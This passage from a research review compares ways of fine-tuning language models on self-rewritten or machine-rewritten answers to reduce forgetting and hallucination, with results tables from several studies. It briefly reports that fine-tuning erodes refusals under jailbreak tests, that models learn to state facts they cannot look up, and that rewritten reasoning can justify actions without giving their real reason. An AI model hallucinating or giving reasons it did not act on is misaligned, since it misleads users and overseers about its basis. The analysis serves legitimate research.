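Replacing many human writers with GPT-4 makes the training text more familiar to the model being trained and probably more consistent. Ren and colleagues did not measure consistency, so their main comparison cannot separate the two. GRAPE offers some evidence that familiarity matters, because its mix of answers from six generators can still beat answers from one. However, the paper does not report how many answers came from each generator, and one or two may have supplied most of them.

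Mixing styles also did little harm in the 2025 experiments. Ren, Chen and Liu combined the three best generation methods for a task while keeping the total at 1,000 examples. Across three tasks and three target models, the mixture beat the best single method in six of nine cases, though its average was 0.3 points lower.

A training set's familiarity depends on the target model, but its consistency does not. One of the 2024 experiments comes close to testing the two separately. Mistral and Llama-2 each drafted answers, and GPT-4 corrected the mistakes with as few changes as possible. Each model then trained on its own corrected drafts and, in another run, on the other's. Averaged over the five tasks, Mistral scored 46.8% with its own drafts and 46.9% with Llama-2's, although Llama-2's were less familiar to it (a perplexity of 3.51 against 2.47). Llama-2 scored 33.2% with its own drafts and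 32.2% with Mistral's. Mistral also scored 46.8% with GPT-4's full answers, but 38.4% with human solutions. A close match to the target model therefore mattered little. The advantage over human solutions came from something the three machine-written sets shared, which could be general familiarity, consistency or clearer steps.

Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the same final answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 while varying which model wrote the reasoning. Replacing Fable's reasoning with a Qwen model's raised the score from 64.6% to 68.3% on one coding test and from 52.4% to 59.5% on another. When a larger Qwen model wrote both the reasoning and the answers, the scores were only 47.0% and 24.6%, so a style from the same model family is not enough. Wang ran each condition once and acknowledges that the comparisons do not isolate family style from other differences.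 Wang also offers the generated reasoning through a data service.

None of these experiments varies familiarity and consistency independently. To do so, researchers could have eight generators restate each verified solution several times without changing the steps. They could then build training sets from one generator's versions or from all eight generators' versions, with low or high perplexity under the target model, and match the sets for length and correctness. They would need a single-generator set for each of the eight, so that one unusually good or bad generator could not determine the result. The single-generator sets should do better at both perplexity levels if consistency helps, and the low-perplexity sets should do better with either one or eight generators if familiarity helps. As a further check, researchers could train a second target model from another family on the same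 sets, which would change the texts' familiarity without changing their consistency.

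## Models that rewrite their own training answers

Ren and colleagues had Mistral restate human solutions so that it would learn a new task better. Self-rewriting can also protect what a model learned earlier. A chat model answers every prompt with the same parameters, so training it on arithmetic can change how it writes letters or responds to dangerous requests. Developers could limit this forgetting by mixing the model's earlier training data into the new set, but companies that release chat models often keep that data private.

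A model should forget less when it is trained on text it might have written itself. If the model gives the next token in a training answer a probability p, training pushes up that token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.05 for a token with p = 0.95 and 0.98 for one with p = 0.02. Another writer's answer usually contains more tokens that the model gives a low probability, so it tends to change the parameters more.

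### Self-distillation fine-tuning

In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method from Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, the target model rewrites each training answer before learning from it. For a prompt x with original answer y, the procedure is:

1. Put x and y into a template that labels y a reference answer and tells the model: "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response."
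2. Sample a new answer ỹ from the target model's distribution f(ỹ | x, y).
3. Check ỹ. For a math problem, extract its final answer and compare it with the one in y.
4. If ỹ passes, set y′ = ỹ. If it fails, fall back to the original answer and set y′ = y.
5. Fine-tune the model with the usual loss, −log f(y′ | x), leaving the reference answer out of the prompt.

The paper uses nearly the same template for every task, with small changes for math. The only check it specifies is a comparison of final answers. Open-ended questions have no final answer to extract, so their rewritten answers may enter the training set unchecked.

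### Results on Dolly and LIMA

Most experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat. The team trained it on 2,000 of Dolly's human-written examples and on all of LIMA. For comparison, they used 2,000 examples from Alpaca and 20,000 from OpenHermes, whose answers come mainly from OpenAI models.

The safe rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers safely, as measured by a keyword search. The jailbreak test adds text to these requests that is designed to make models comply. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

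| Training answers | Safe rate | Safe rate under jailbreak | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before fine-tuning) | 99.81% | 88.85% | 66.04% |
| Dolly, original | 81.73% | 26.54% | 22.09% |
| Dolly, self-rewritten | 96.35% | 72.69% | 61.60% |
| LIMA, original | 81.35% | 58.08% | 41.34% |
| LIMA, self-rewritten | 94.42% | 78.08% | 59.38% |
| Alpaca, original | 86.54% | 52.69% | 27.62% |
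| Alpaca, self-rewritten | 96.15% | 86.15% | 65.07% |
| OpenHermes, original | 91.54% | 61.54% | 65.28% |
| OpenHermes, self-rewritten | 95.96% | 87.50% | 72.91% |

Fine-tuning on two thousand ordinary human answers cut the safe rate under jailbreak from 88.85% to 26.54%. Self-rewriting prevented about three quarters of that loss on Dolly and two thirds on LIMA. However, the Dolly row combines two runs with slightly different templates. The template described above gave a jailbreak safe rate of 72.69% and a win rate of 57.52%, while one containing the phrase "Refer to the reference answer" gave 69.62% and 61.60%.

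Some of the measured damage may reflect a change in style. If the keyword search looks for typical refusal phrases, it could miss refusals from a model that has learned to write like Dolly's authors. GPT-4 may also have preferred longer answers, and the win rate doesn't correct for length. Neither effect is likely to explain a fall of 62 points, but both would favor a method that preserves the model's original style.

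A training set with a consistent style can evidently do as much damage as a mixed one if that style differs from the target model's own. A single OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca answers, yet training on them still cut the jailbreak safe rate to 52.69%. LIMA's deliberately uniform style didn't prevent forgetting either.

Self-rewriting did not prevent the model from learning new tasks. Training on the human solutions in GSM8K raised its accuracy on that test from 29.4% to 31.9%, but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 66.04% to 23.38%. With self-rewritten solutions, accuracy reached 34.4% and the win rate was 66.73%. On a set of function calls, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 34.8% with the original answers and to 36.6% with the rewritten ones. The rewritten answers led to lower accuracy only on code, at 18.3% against 18.9%, a difference of one problem.

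Yang and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing a growing share of the original answers with rewritten ones. As the share rose, the fine-tuned model's parameters and outputs stayed closer to the starting model's, and it scored higher on math, safety and general helpfulness. These results fit the idea that unfamiliar text causes forgetting, although the rewritten answers also differed in length and detail.

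### Good and bad habits alike

Self-rewriting preserves the model's existing behavior, good or bad. As the Llama 2 case showed, a model that trains on its own unselected samples learns nothing on average. Self-rewriting is close to this, except that the reference answer supplies most of what is new.

In one of the function-call examples, the prompt asks for a single string, and the original answer contains only the function call. The rewritten answer repeats the call but adds a heading and a paragraph of explanation, despite the instruction. Training on this answer preserves the model's wordy style, which probably helps on AlpacaEval but could break a program that expects only the call.

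The safety results likewise depend on the starting model. Yang and colleagues tested chat models that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. For example, fine-tuning Llama 3 on function calls with the original answers lowered its jailbreak safe rate from 94.81% to 79.81%, while using rewritten answers raised it to 96.15%. If the starting model complied with most harmful requests, there would be no reason to expect the same procedure to produce safe behavior. The procedure would also be a poor way to remove a habit, such as the needless refusals that Meta's team found after safety context distillation.

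### SFT as learning from another policy's data

A second explanation for forgetting and unstable training comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. Learning is on-policy if the model trains on its own current outputs and off-policy if it trains on text from any other source, so SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy.

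Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, start from this view. Suppose each response has a reward r(x, y), such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The aim is to maximize the average reward of the target model's policy π, but the data come from the authors' policy, s. An average over the authors' responses can stand in for the average over the model's if each response gets an importance weight:

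w(x, y) = π(y | x) / s(y | x)

For example, suppose an author solves 99% of problems with equations and 1% in words, while the target model uses equations 10% of the time and words 90%. Each equation solution then has a weight of about 0.1 and each verbal solution a weight of 90. In a typical sample of 100 demonstrations, the single verbal one has about 90% of the total weight. If the sample contains no verbal solutions, or two, the estimate changes greatly. This problem gets worse as the two policies move further apart. Rewriting the demonstrations brings the policies closer before training starts.

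Ordinary SFT does not use these weights, though. It weights every demonstration equally and never estimates the model's expected reward. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses importance weights to explain forgetting, but cautions that they are only an interpretation and that SFT is not an off-policy reinforcement-learning algorithm. In particular, an unlikely token doesn't produce an unlimited update, because the push of 1 − p cannot exceed 1.

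Zhao and colleagues add a weight to the loss in one version of their method, but it differs from the one in the theory. They apply it token by token and set the denominator to 1, because they don't know how likely the demonstrations' writers were to produce each token. The weight is then p, the model's own probability for the token, as in an earlier method called Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). This reduces the push to p(1 − p), so a token with a probability of 1% has almost no effect. The weights never exceed 1, so the extreme values in the example can't occur. DFT largely ignores the unfamiliar tokens that rewriting tries to replace.

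### Solving alone, retelling or falling back

The rewriting procedure in *Mind the Gap* uses the reference solution only when the model needs it:

1. The target model tries each problem ten times without help. If any attempt reaches the correct final answer, a random correct one becomes the training response.
2. If all ten fail, the model sees the reference solution and solves the problem "in your own way, not by copying". It again gets ten attempts, and a random correct one enters the training set.
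3. If these fail too, the original solution stays.

The procedure starts with regeneration, using the final answer as a filter, followed by self-rewriting and then fallback. The team applied it to about 48,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection of math problems with solutions.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model without explicit instruction tuning, solved 28,752 problems alone and successfully retold the reference solutions to another 11,620. The remaining 7,634 kept their original solutions. The reference solutions' reasoning therefore had no influence on 60% of the training responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved slightly fewer problems alone (26,947) but retold more solutions (16,335), leaving 4,719 originals. The researchers attribute the difference in retelling to Llama's better instruction following.

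The next table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks, each run 16 times.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.67% | 15.41% |
| SFT, original solutions | 23.23% | 11.39% |
| SFT, rewritten set | 30.33% | 19.14% |
| DFT, original solutions | 36.61% | 22.54% |
| DFT, rewritten set | 42.03% | 24.05% |

SFT on the original solutions made Llama worse at the subject it was trained on, while SFT on the rewritten solutions made it better. Qwen's accuracy was 23.23% after SFT on the original solutions and 30.33% after SFT on the rewritten ones. Changing the loss function helped both models more than rewriting the data, since DFT on the original solutions beat SFT on the rewritten ones. DFT on the rewritten solutions worked best.

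The evaluation sampled answers at temperature 1, so a model would score higher if it merely became more confident in answers it already favored. Training on its own correct samples could easily have that effect. The benchmarks covered only math, so they do not measure forgetting in other areas.

Log-probabilities suggest that retelling brings solutions only a little closer to what the model would write on its own. Under Qwen, the average log-probability of a whole solution rose from −184 to −83 when the model's unaided answers replaced the originals, but only from −281 to −259 when retold solutions did. Solution length could explain part of the difference, and the problems with retold solutions were also harder.

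Retelling solutions was nearly as useful as solving problems alone. In the DFT experiments with Qwen, replacing only the solutions to problems the model had solved alone raised accuracy from 36.61% to 38.83%. Replacing only those it had retold raised accuracy to 38.36%, although there were fewer than half as many. Familiarity may therefore explain only part of the gain, and retelling may also help by making solutions to difficult problems clearer.

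### The "expert" solutions in NuminaMath

Zhao and colleagues call the original solutions expert demonstrations, but much of NuminaMath is machine-written or machine-edited. In Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize*, the dataset's creators describe how they processed exam papers and forum posts. They extracted the text from PDFs, split it into problems and solutions, translated it into English, "realigned" the solutions into step-by-step reasoning, and standardized the final answers. They don't specify what did the realigning. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) cites NuminaMath as an example of using models like GPT-4 to augment and reformat problems and solutions.

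Other parts of NuminaMath never had a human solution. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) lists nine sources for the dataset's roughly 860,000 problems. One is Orca-Math, a synthetic collection of 153,314 grade-school problems. Two more are synthetic sets, which *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes as derived from the MATH dataset and competition problems. Subtracting the listed sizes of the other sources leaves about 230,000 problems for these two. Roughly 45% of NuminaMath is therefore synthetic, and a model has processed much of the rest.

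The experiment in *Mind the Gap* thus mostly compares a model's own solutions with text that other models wrote or edited. It supports the claim that a model learns better from its own solutions but provides little evidence about the effect of replacing human writing. The original set may already have been fairly uniform in style, especially after the realignment.

The answer check is also imperfect. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that NuminaMath's solutions are not guaranteed to be correct. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly fails the check, so wrong references may collect in the fallback group. A lucky guess can also pass the check. Albalak and colleagues found 96,804 multiple-choice questions in the Chinese exam subset alone, after removing near-duplicates. A model that guesses at random among four options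 has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, and the procedure would keep the correct attempt whatever its reasoning.

### A rewriter trained by reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues object that a model writes differently when it sees a reference solution. The small gain in probability for retold solutions in *Mind the Gap* fits this objection. SDFT samples rewritten answers from f(ỹ | x, y), the model's distribution when it can see the reference, but trains f(ỹ | x), its distribution without the reference, so a rewritten answer can be likely when the model sees the reference but unlikely when it doesn't. Wang and colleagues also argue that using one fixed template for every example pushes the rewritten answers into similar phrasing and layout, even though many other versions would be equally valid.

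Their alternative is to train the rewriter. They freeze the target model and train LoRA parameters on top of it by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the rewriter sees the reference and samples ten candidate solutions. It then learns to favor the candidates that score better than the rest of the group, a method known as GRPO. The reward is

r = g + g(λ1 d + λ2 v)

where g is a correctness gate, d rewards likelihood, v rewards diversity, and λ1 and λ2 set their importance.

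The gate g is 1 if a candidate passes two checks and 0 otherwise. A program first checks the final answer. If it is correct, DeepSeek-V3.2 judges whether the reasoning is sound. A candidate that fails either check gets no reward, however natural it sounds. When incorrect candidates also received the other rewards, average math accuracy after SFT fell from 21.12% to 19.52%.

The likelihood reward addresses the first objection directly. It uses the frozen model's average loss per token on the candidate, given only the problem and not the reference. The researchers standardize this loss among the candidates that passed the gate, so that z is the number of standard deviations above the group's mean, and set

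d = 1 / (1 + exp(z))

A candidate one standard deviation more predictable than average gets 0.73, and one that is equally far in the other direction gets 0.27.

To measure diversity, a separate model turns each passing candidate into a vector that represents its meaning. The reward v is the amount by which a candidate raises the average distance between pairs in the group, or zero if it lowers it. Suppose two of three candidates are identical and the third is at distance 0.2 from both, so the average distance is 0.133. Removing the third candidate would lower the average to 0, so that candidate earns 0.133. Removing one of the duplicates would raise the average to 0.2, so the duplicates earn nothing.

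After training, the rewriter produces one solution per problem by greedy decoding. The original solution replaces any rewrite that fails the gate, and the target model then trains on the resulting set with ordinary SFT. The diversity reward affects this set only indirectly, because it compares alternative rewrites of the same solution and the set contains only one version of each.

The paper's worked example suggests that the rewriter follows its own template. The problem is to find the largest three-digit number in base 8 that is divisible by 7. The original solution has a loss of 0.74 per token, a rewrite made with a fixed prompt has 0.63, and the trained rewriter's version has 0.44. The trained rewriter's version has six numbered steps, starting with "Understand the problem", and states several times that the answer is 777. It is the longest of the three, although Wang and colleagues say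 it keeps only the essentials. Repetition lowers the average loss per token, so the likelihood reward may favor this kind of padding.

### Comparison with the earlier methods

The team trained three models on 50,000 solutions from NuminaMath and OpenMathReasoning, whose solutions come from open models, and trained the rewriter on another 50,000. This comparison therefore also makes little use of human demonstrations. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. General accuracy is measured on three broad exam benchmarks with their math questions removed, and computing time includes training the rewriter for methods that use one.

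| Method | Math accuracy | General accuracy | Rewritten solutions that pass the gate | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.90% | 45.21% | Not applicable | None |
| SFT on original solutions | 21.81% | 37.26% | Not applicable | 5.5 |
| SDFT | 19.84% | 40.32% | 66.33% | 7.1 |
| Mind the Gap rewriting | 20.30% | 40.44% | 67.42% | 8.1 |
| GRPO on the target model itself | 19.83% | 43.18% | Not applicable | 33.4 |
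| Trained rewriter, then SFT | 21.12% | 43.17% | 74.96% | 45.5 |

SFT on the original solutions gained about three points in math and lost eight elsewhere. With SDFT, accuracy elsewhere fell less, but most of the math gain disappeared. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, SDFT usually matched or beat plain training on the new task. The trained rewriter kept most of the math gain and lost only two points elsewhere. It matched direct reinforcement learning in general accuracy and gained more in math.

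Results were similar for the other two models. Mistral-7B's general accuracy fell from 40.53% to 32.76% with SFT, but only to 37.55% with the trained rewriter, which also produced a higher math score (16.47% against 15.37%). For the smallest Llama, SFT scored slightly higher in math (15.40% against 15.10%) but reduced general accuracy more.

The methods' math scores differ only slightly, and the score on one of the five tests can change only in steps of 2.5 points. The gains in general accuracy are larger and hold up in repeated runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *Mind the Gap*, which originally gave the model ten attempts at each stage and worked best with the DFT loss. The comparison used ordinary SFT and apparently allowed only one unaided attempt.

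Experiments that removed parts of the reward support familiarity as a cause of better retention more directly than the comparisons between human and GPT-4 solutions did, because the generator was the same model throughout. General accuracy fell from 43.17% to 39.37% without the likelihood reward, and to 40.93% without the diversity reward. With the correctness gate alone, 78.25% of rewritten solutions passed, the highest share of any version, but general accuracy was only 39.23%, so more correct rewrites are not enough to prevent forgetting.

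When the team dropped the quarter of examples that still had their original solutions because the model couldn't rewrite them, general accuracy rose from 43.17% to 43.70%, but math accuracy fell from 21.12% to 20.30%. The dropped examples were probably among the hardest, and so among the most useful for training.

The losses in general ability here are much larger than in the SDFT experiments, where scores on knowledge tests barely changed even after plain training. Wang and colleagues used more data and updated all of the model's parameters during SFT, while Yang and colleagues mostly used LoRA. The newer tests also required a worked answer ending in a boxed letter, so some of the measured forgetting might be failure to follow this format after training on boxed numbers.

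Training the rewriter took 38 of the 45.5 GPU-hours, but a developer can reuse it for the same target model. The rewriter trained on math also worked on medical questions. SFT on its rewritten answers gave 63.85% on a medical exam, compared with 64.78% for the original answers, and 43.22% in general accuracy, compared with 35.60%. The researchers regard this result as preliminary. They tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and did not check DeepSeek's judgments of the reasoning against human judgments.

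### On-policy self-distillation

A different method shares SDFT's name and abbreviation. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) also show a model a demonstration and use that model to teach a copy that doesn't see the demonstration. But the student, rather than the teacher, writes the answer used for training. At each position in that answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's.

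In its theoretical form, the loss is

L = E[log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, c)]

where c is the demonstration and E is the average over answers y sampled from the student. The second term belongs to the teacher, which training treats as fixed at each step. In practice, the team got better results from a related measure of the difference between the two distributions, and used a running average of the student's recent parameters as the teacher.

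| | SDFT (2024) | On-policy SDFT (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the training text | The model with the reference in view | The model without the demonstration |
| When | Once, before training | Throughout training |
| What the model learns from | The tokens of the rewritten answer | The teacher's probabilities at each position |

The difference matters when a model makes mistakes. Training on finished answers only teaches the model how to continue from a good beginning, so if it later makes a mistake early in an answer, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training set. In the on-policy version, the model makes such mistakes during training, and the teacher's probabilities indicate how to recover.

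On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of examples on its own and 100% when shown the demonstration, so it could serve as a good teacher. Training a student on the teacher's finished answers, as in the 2024 method, worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than on-policy training. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether training had only made the model more likely to give answers it already tended to give. Its advantage remained when they counted a problem as solved if any of up to 128 attempts succeeded.

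The method needs a model that can learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it beat SFT by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by four points with a 7-billion-parameter one, but it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model. Training took about four times as long as SFT. It was also hard to use the method to turn a model that did not reason step by step into one that did. Like the 2024 method, this method is better at preserving a model's way of writing than at changing it.

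On-policy training doesn't fully answer the objection about the reference either, because the student writes without seeing the demonstration but its targets still come from a teacher that sees it. Some students began answers with "Based on the text..." when their prompts contained no text, and ignoring the first few tokens in the loss suppressed this. *iSDFT* (2026) raises a related concern, that the original method treats the teacher as the complete solution at every position and not just as a guide to the direction of improvement.

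## What rewriting keeps and changes in human content

Most demonstrations, unlike math solutions, have no final answer to check a rewrite against, so a rewritten response can lose facts, add new ones or reach a different conclusion without anyone noticing. Evidence on how much of the original content survives comes from rewritten web pages, customer-support replies and instructions for robots, and from studies of machine editing.

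### Web pages turned into answers

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, started from human text that nobody had written as an answer. Their method has three steps:

1. A Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on 3,200 examples from the crowdsourced Open Assistant collection, reads a web page and invents an instruction that the page could answer.
2. A second model scores the match between page and instruction from 1 to 5. Only pairs with a score of 5, about 14% of the pool, go on to the next step.
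3. Llama-2-70B-chat rewrites the page as an answer to the instruction.

The rewriting prompt tells the model to copy text where possible and to try not to add facts. But it asks for an engaging answer "reflecting expert knowledge", which may encourage the model to add facts anyway.

To find out what the pages contributed, the team also had Llama-2-70B-chat answer the same instructions without seeing them. They compared the resulting sets of texts using a similarity score that Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in *MAUVE* (2021). GPT-2 turns each text into a vector, and the method groups the vectors into clusters. Let P and Q be the shares of each set's texts that fall into each cluster. For every weight λ between 0 and 1, the method forms the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and plots the point

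(exp(−c KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c KL(P‖R)))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly R predicts texts drawn from Q or P, and c is a constant, usually 5. The MAUVE score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 if the two sets have the same distribution and close to 0 if they share no clusters.

The scale is far from linear. The last column of the table shows what share of each set would lie in shared clusters, with c = 5, if the two sets were distributed identically within those clusters.

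| Sets compared | MAUVE score | Shared portion in the simplified case |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerated answers and other regenerated answers | 0.960 | 96% |
| Regenerated and rewritten answers | 0.340 | 73% |
| Regenerated answers and web pages | 0.034 | 34% |

If Llama had ignored the pages while rewriting, the rewritten answers would have had a MAUVE score of about 0.96 against the regenerated ones. The pages therefore clearly influenced the rewritten answers. However, Nguyen and colleagues report no score for the rewritten answers against the original pages, which would measure more directly what the rewriting kept. MAUVE also compares whole sets of text, and its score depends on both style and content. Shuffling the rewritten answers among the prompts would not change the score, so it cannot show whether each answer kept the facts from its own page.

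### What the human source added

Rewriting a page can preserve its facts, but also its irrelevant material. In one example, the page describes the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's first tour of the Soviet Union and Hungary, in November 1990, and the two recordings made on it. The rewritten answer keeps the date and both recordings, along with some irrelevant congratulations to a conductor. Without the page, Llama dated the tour to 1971 and described different recordings, one of them as a Grammy winner.

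Another source is a one-sentence announcement that Apple has bought the music app Shazam. Llama expanded it into a long press release with quotations from the heads of both companies, none of which appear in the source. This pair had received the top score before rewriting.

A third page criticizes San Jose's light rail system. The rewrite keeps several statistics but drops the cost per passenger and the comparisons with other cities. It also turns a writer's memory of riding the slow trains in 1990 into an impersonal statement that the trains are slow.

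The team then fine-tuned Llama-2-70B separately on 25,600 rewritten answers and 25,600 regenerated ones. The AlpacaEval win rate was 90.22% with the rewritten answers and 87.58% with the regenerated ones. Training on 51,200 filtered but unrewritten pages gave 87.42%, so combining human text with the generator worked better than using either alone. The rewritten and regenerated sets used the same prompts and generator, so the difference between their results favors keeping a human source.

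The advantage is small and depends on the test. A difference of 2.6 points is about 1.7 standard errors if the two win rates are independent. On the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge, the win rates were 17.90% and 17.80%. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, they were 17.55% and 17.50%. The model trained on rewritten answers did better on the MMLU knowledge test (62.7% against 60.8%) but worse on school science questions (69.7% against 70.9%).

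Web pages also favor rewriting more than commissioned demonstrations do. In this experiment, a model invented each question to fit an existing page, so the page often contained details that the generator could not supply from memory. An annotator answers a question that already exists, and may know less about it than the generator does. In the SCAR experiments, where people had answered existing questions, GPT-3.5's regenerated answers were generally better training data than its rewritten ones. A human source is most useful when it contains information the generator lacks. Web pages also rarely record a decision about whether to help with a request, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether rewriting preserves an author's judgment.

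### Operators who can see more than the model

In customer support, even a correct human answer can teach a model to make things up. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that answers questions about a bank's referral program. The agent can search a knowledge base and look up some customer records, but human operators have access to more. If an operator sees in an internal system that a bonus will arrive on Friday and tells the customer, a model trained on that reply learns to promise dates it cannot look up.

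A GPT-5.2 agent split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and checked each one against the knowledge base and recorded customer data. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims. About half of the others involved missing or incomplete customer records, and the rest involved undocumented rules and procedures. Operator errors were rare, affecting at most about 5% of the examples inspected in a manual review.

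The checker probably overstates the share of claims without full support, because the team tuned it to raise false alarms rather than miss problems. In a test on 100 examples, 66% of its flags were correct, and it found 90% of the claims that lacked full support. If those rates apply to the whole set, the true share is closer to 18% than 25%.

The team then had a model rewrite each reply in the operator's style, using only the supported claims, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on the rewritten replies. For comparison, they also trained Qwen3.6-27B on records of GPT-5.5 doing the agent's job, including its searches, its criticism of its own draft and its final answer. In one version, they removed every record whose answer a judge model had flagged for hallucination. Hallucination here meant an unsupported or distorted claim or a breach of the response rules.

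| Training data | Text answers flagged for hallucination | Cases in which the model addressed the customer's need | Cases answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Rewritten operator replies | 23.7% | 55.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.5 records, unfiltered | 19.5% | 78.3% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.5 records, filtered | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |

The gap between 23.7% and 13.6% is weak evidence that rewriting causes hallucination. The judge that filtered the GPT-5.5 records also scored the test, which gave the filtered version an advantage. The 23.7% rate for the rewritten replies is within the range of 23.4% to 27.4% for other unfiltered versions, which differed in the amount of data or in added examples of recovering from repeated searches. The paper has no result for a model trained on the operators' original replies, so it does not show whether rewriting made hallucination more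 or less common.

The checking method may explain some of the remaining hallucinations. The checker compared claims with the full knowledge base and customer records, while the judge counted only evidence the agent had retrieved in that conversation. A rewritten reply replaced the final answer in an existing agent record, so it could include a true fact the agent had never looked up. Training on such examples would teach the model to state facts without looking them up. The team did not test this explanation.

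The loss of usefulness is clearer. The model trained on rewritten replies addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of cases, far below any version trained on GPT-5.5 records. Stoianov and colleagues suggest that removing unsupported claims can leave a "grounded but incomplete" answer. For example, suppose an operator tells a customer that a bonus is missing because a friend's application failed a check. If the agent can't see that check, the rewritten reply may contain only the general payment rules. It might be more useful to search for other evidence or hand the customer to an operator, but a rewriter that changes only the final text can do neither. The team did not separately assess how useful the rewritten replies were.

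Reinforcement learning still used the operators' replies. The main part of the reward was p(0.3 + 0.7c), where p measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports its answer, and c measures how much of the operator's verified information the answer covers. A fully supported answer gets 0.3 if it covers none of that information and 1 if it covers all of it, before adjustments for whether it meets the customer's need. The final agent had a hallucination rate of 8.6% and answered 88.9% of cases in text, but it addressed the customer's need less often than the filtered fine-tuned model (71.5%).

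An earlier version of the reward provides more direct evidence about unverifiable human claims. Hallucinations appeared in 39.1% of the agent's answers when it earned credit for covering any operator claim, and in 32.5% when only verified claims counted. But the share of cases in which the agent addressed the customer's need also fell, from 72.6% to 68.3%.

### Removing facts the model does not know

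Human answers may contain facts that a chat model did not learn in pretraining and cannot look up without tools. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting can remove such facts in *Stick to What You Know*. They used 3,468 English prompts and human answers from Open Assistant, and their main target model was Qwen3-4B. For each factual claim in an answer, GPT-5-mini wrote five differently worded questions, and the target model answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a matching answer and no more than two produced a contradictory one.

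About 79% of the factual claims passed the test. GPT-5-mini then removed the unknown claims but kept the human answer's style and structure, or wrote a refusal if too little remained. The table shows how the fine-tuned models did when asked for biographies of 500 people.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
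| Factual answers regenerated by the target model | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Human answers without the unknown claims | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Removing the unknown claims cut the number of unsupported statements from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported ones. The resulting model refused half of the requests, almost always when the model trained on the original answers had made false claims about the person. Having the target model regenerate the answers didn't help, presumably because its own answers already contained errors.

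The rewritten set also contained new refusals, which might have caused the change by themselves. To rule this out, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only which factual claims the answers kept.

| Known claims among the factual claims kept | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
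| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The refusals in the training set had little effect on biographies unless the other answers stayed within the model's knowledge. When half of the claims were unknown to the model, the result was almost as bad as when all of them were. The answers in the three sets differed somewhat in their number of claims, and the experiment used only one model and one dataset. Still, the result supports the view that human answers can teach a model to guess and that rewriting them can reduce this guessing.

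The method also made the model refuse when it should have answered. On a test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. A developer might accept these refusals if they care more about the model admitting ignorance than about it being as informative as possible.

### Instructions based on a missing memory

A robotics experiment had a similar mismatch, except that a model wrote the original responses. In *AgenticRoboRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to direct a robot arm, using responses from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The larger model had access to notes on earlier attempts at the same tasks, but the smaller model would have to work without them.

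The team flagged a response if it used words that refer to the memory, repeated eight consecutive words from it, or contained a number that appeared only in a memory result the smaller model would not see. A model rewrote the reasoning and text that referred to the memory, and a judge checked the result. The commands to the robot did not change. In the alternative version, the team left flagged responses out of training.

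| Treatment of flagged responses | Training responses | Training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 27,110 | 424 | 55.2% |
| Rewritten and filtered | 40,047 | 438 | 60.2% |
| Rewritten and filtered | 40,047 | 626 | 64.6% |

Without fine-tuning, the smaller model succeeded in 18.1% of the 800 test episodes. About half of rewriting's advantage remained after a similar number of training steps. But the rewritten set also covered more kinds of situations, and Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

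Rewriting probably worked better for the robot commands than for customer support because the commands were still correct without the references to the notes, whereas an operator's reply without its key fact may not help the customer. The robot tests also used the same tasks as training, with different starting positions, so the smaller model could learn some of what was in the notes, but a fact about one customer's account is of no use for the next customer. The smaller model's best fine-tuned version succeeded in 65.1% of episodes, compared with 57.9% for the larger model without its notes.

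Keeping the commands can also produce reasoning that sounds plausible but doesn't give the real reason for an action. If the larger model chose the action only because of its notes, the rewritten reasoning has to justify it in some other way.

### Light edits to meaning and voice

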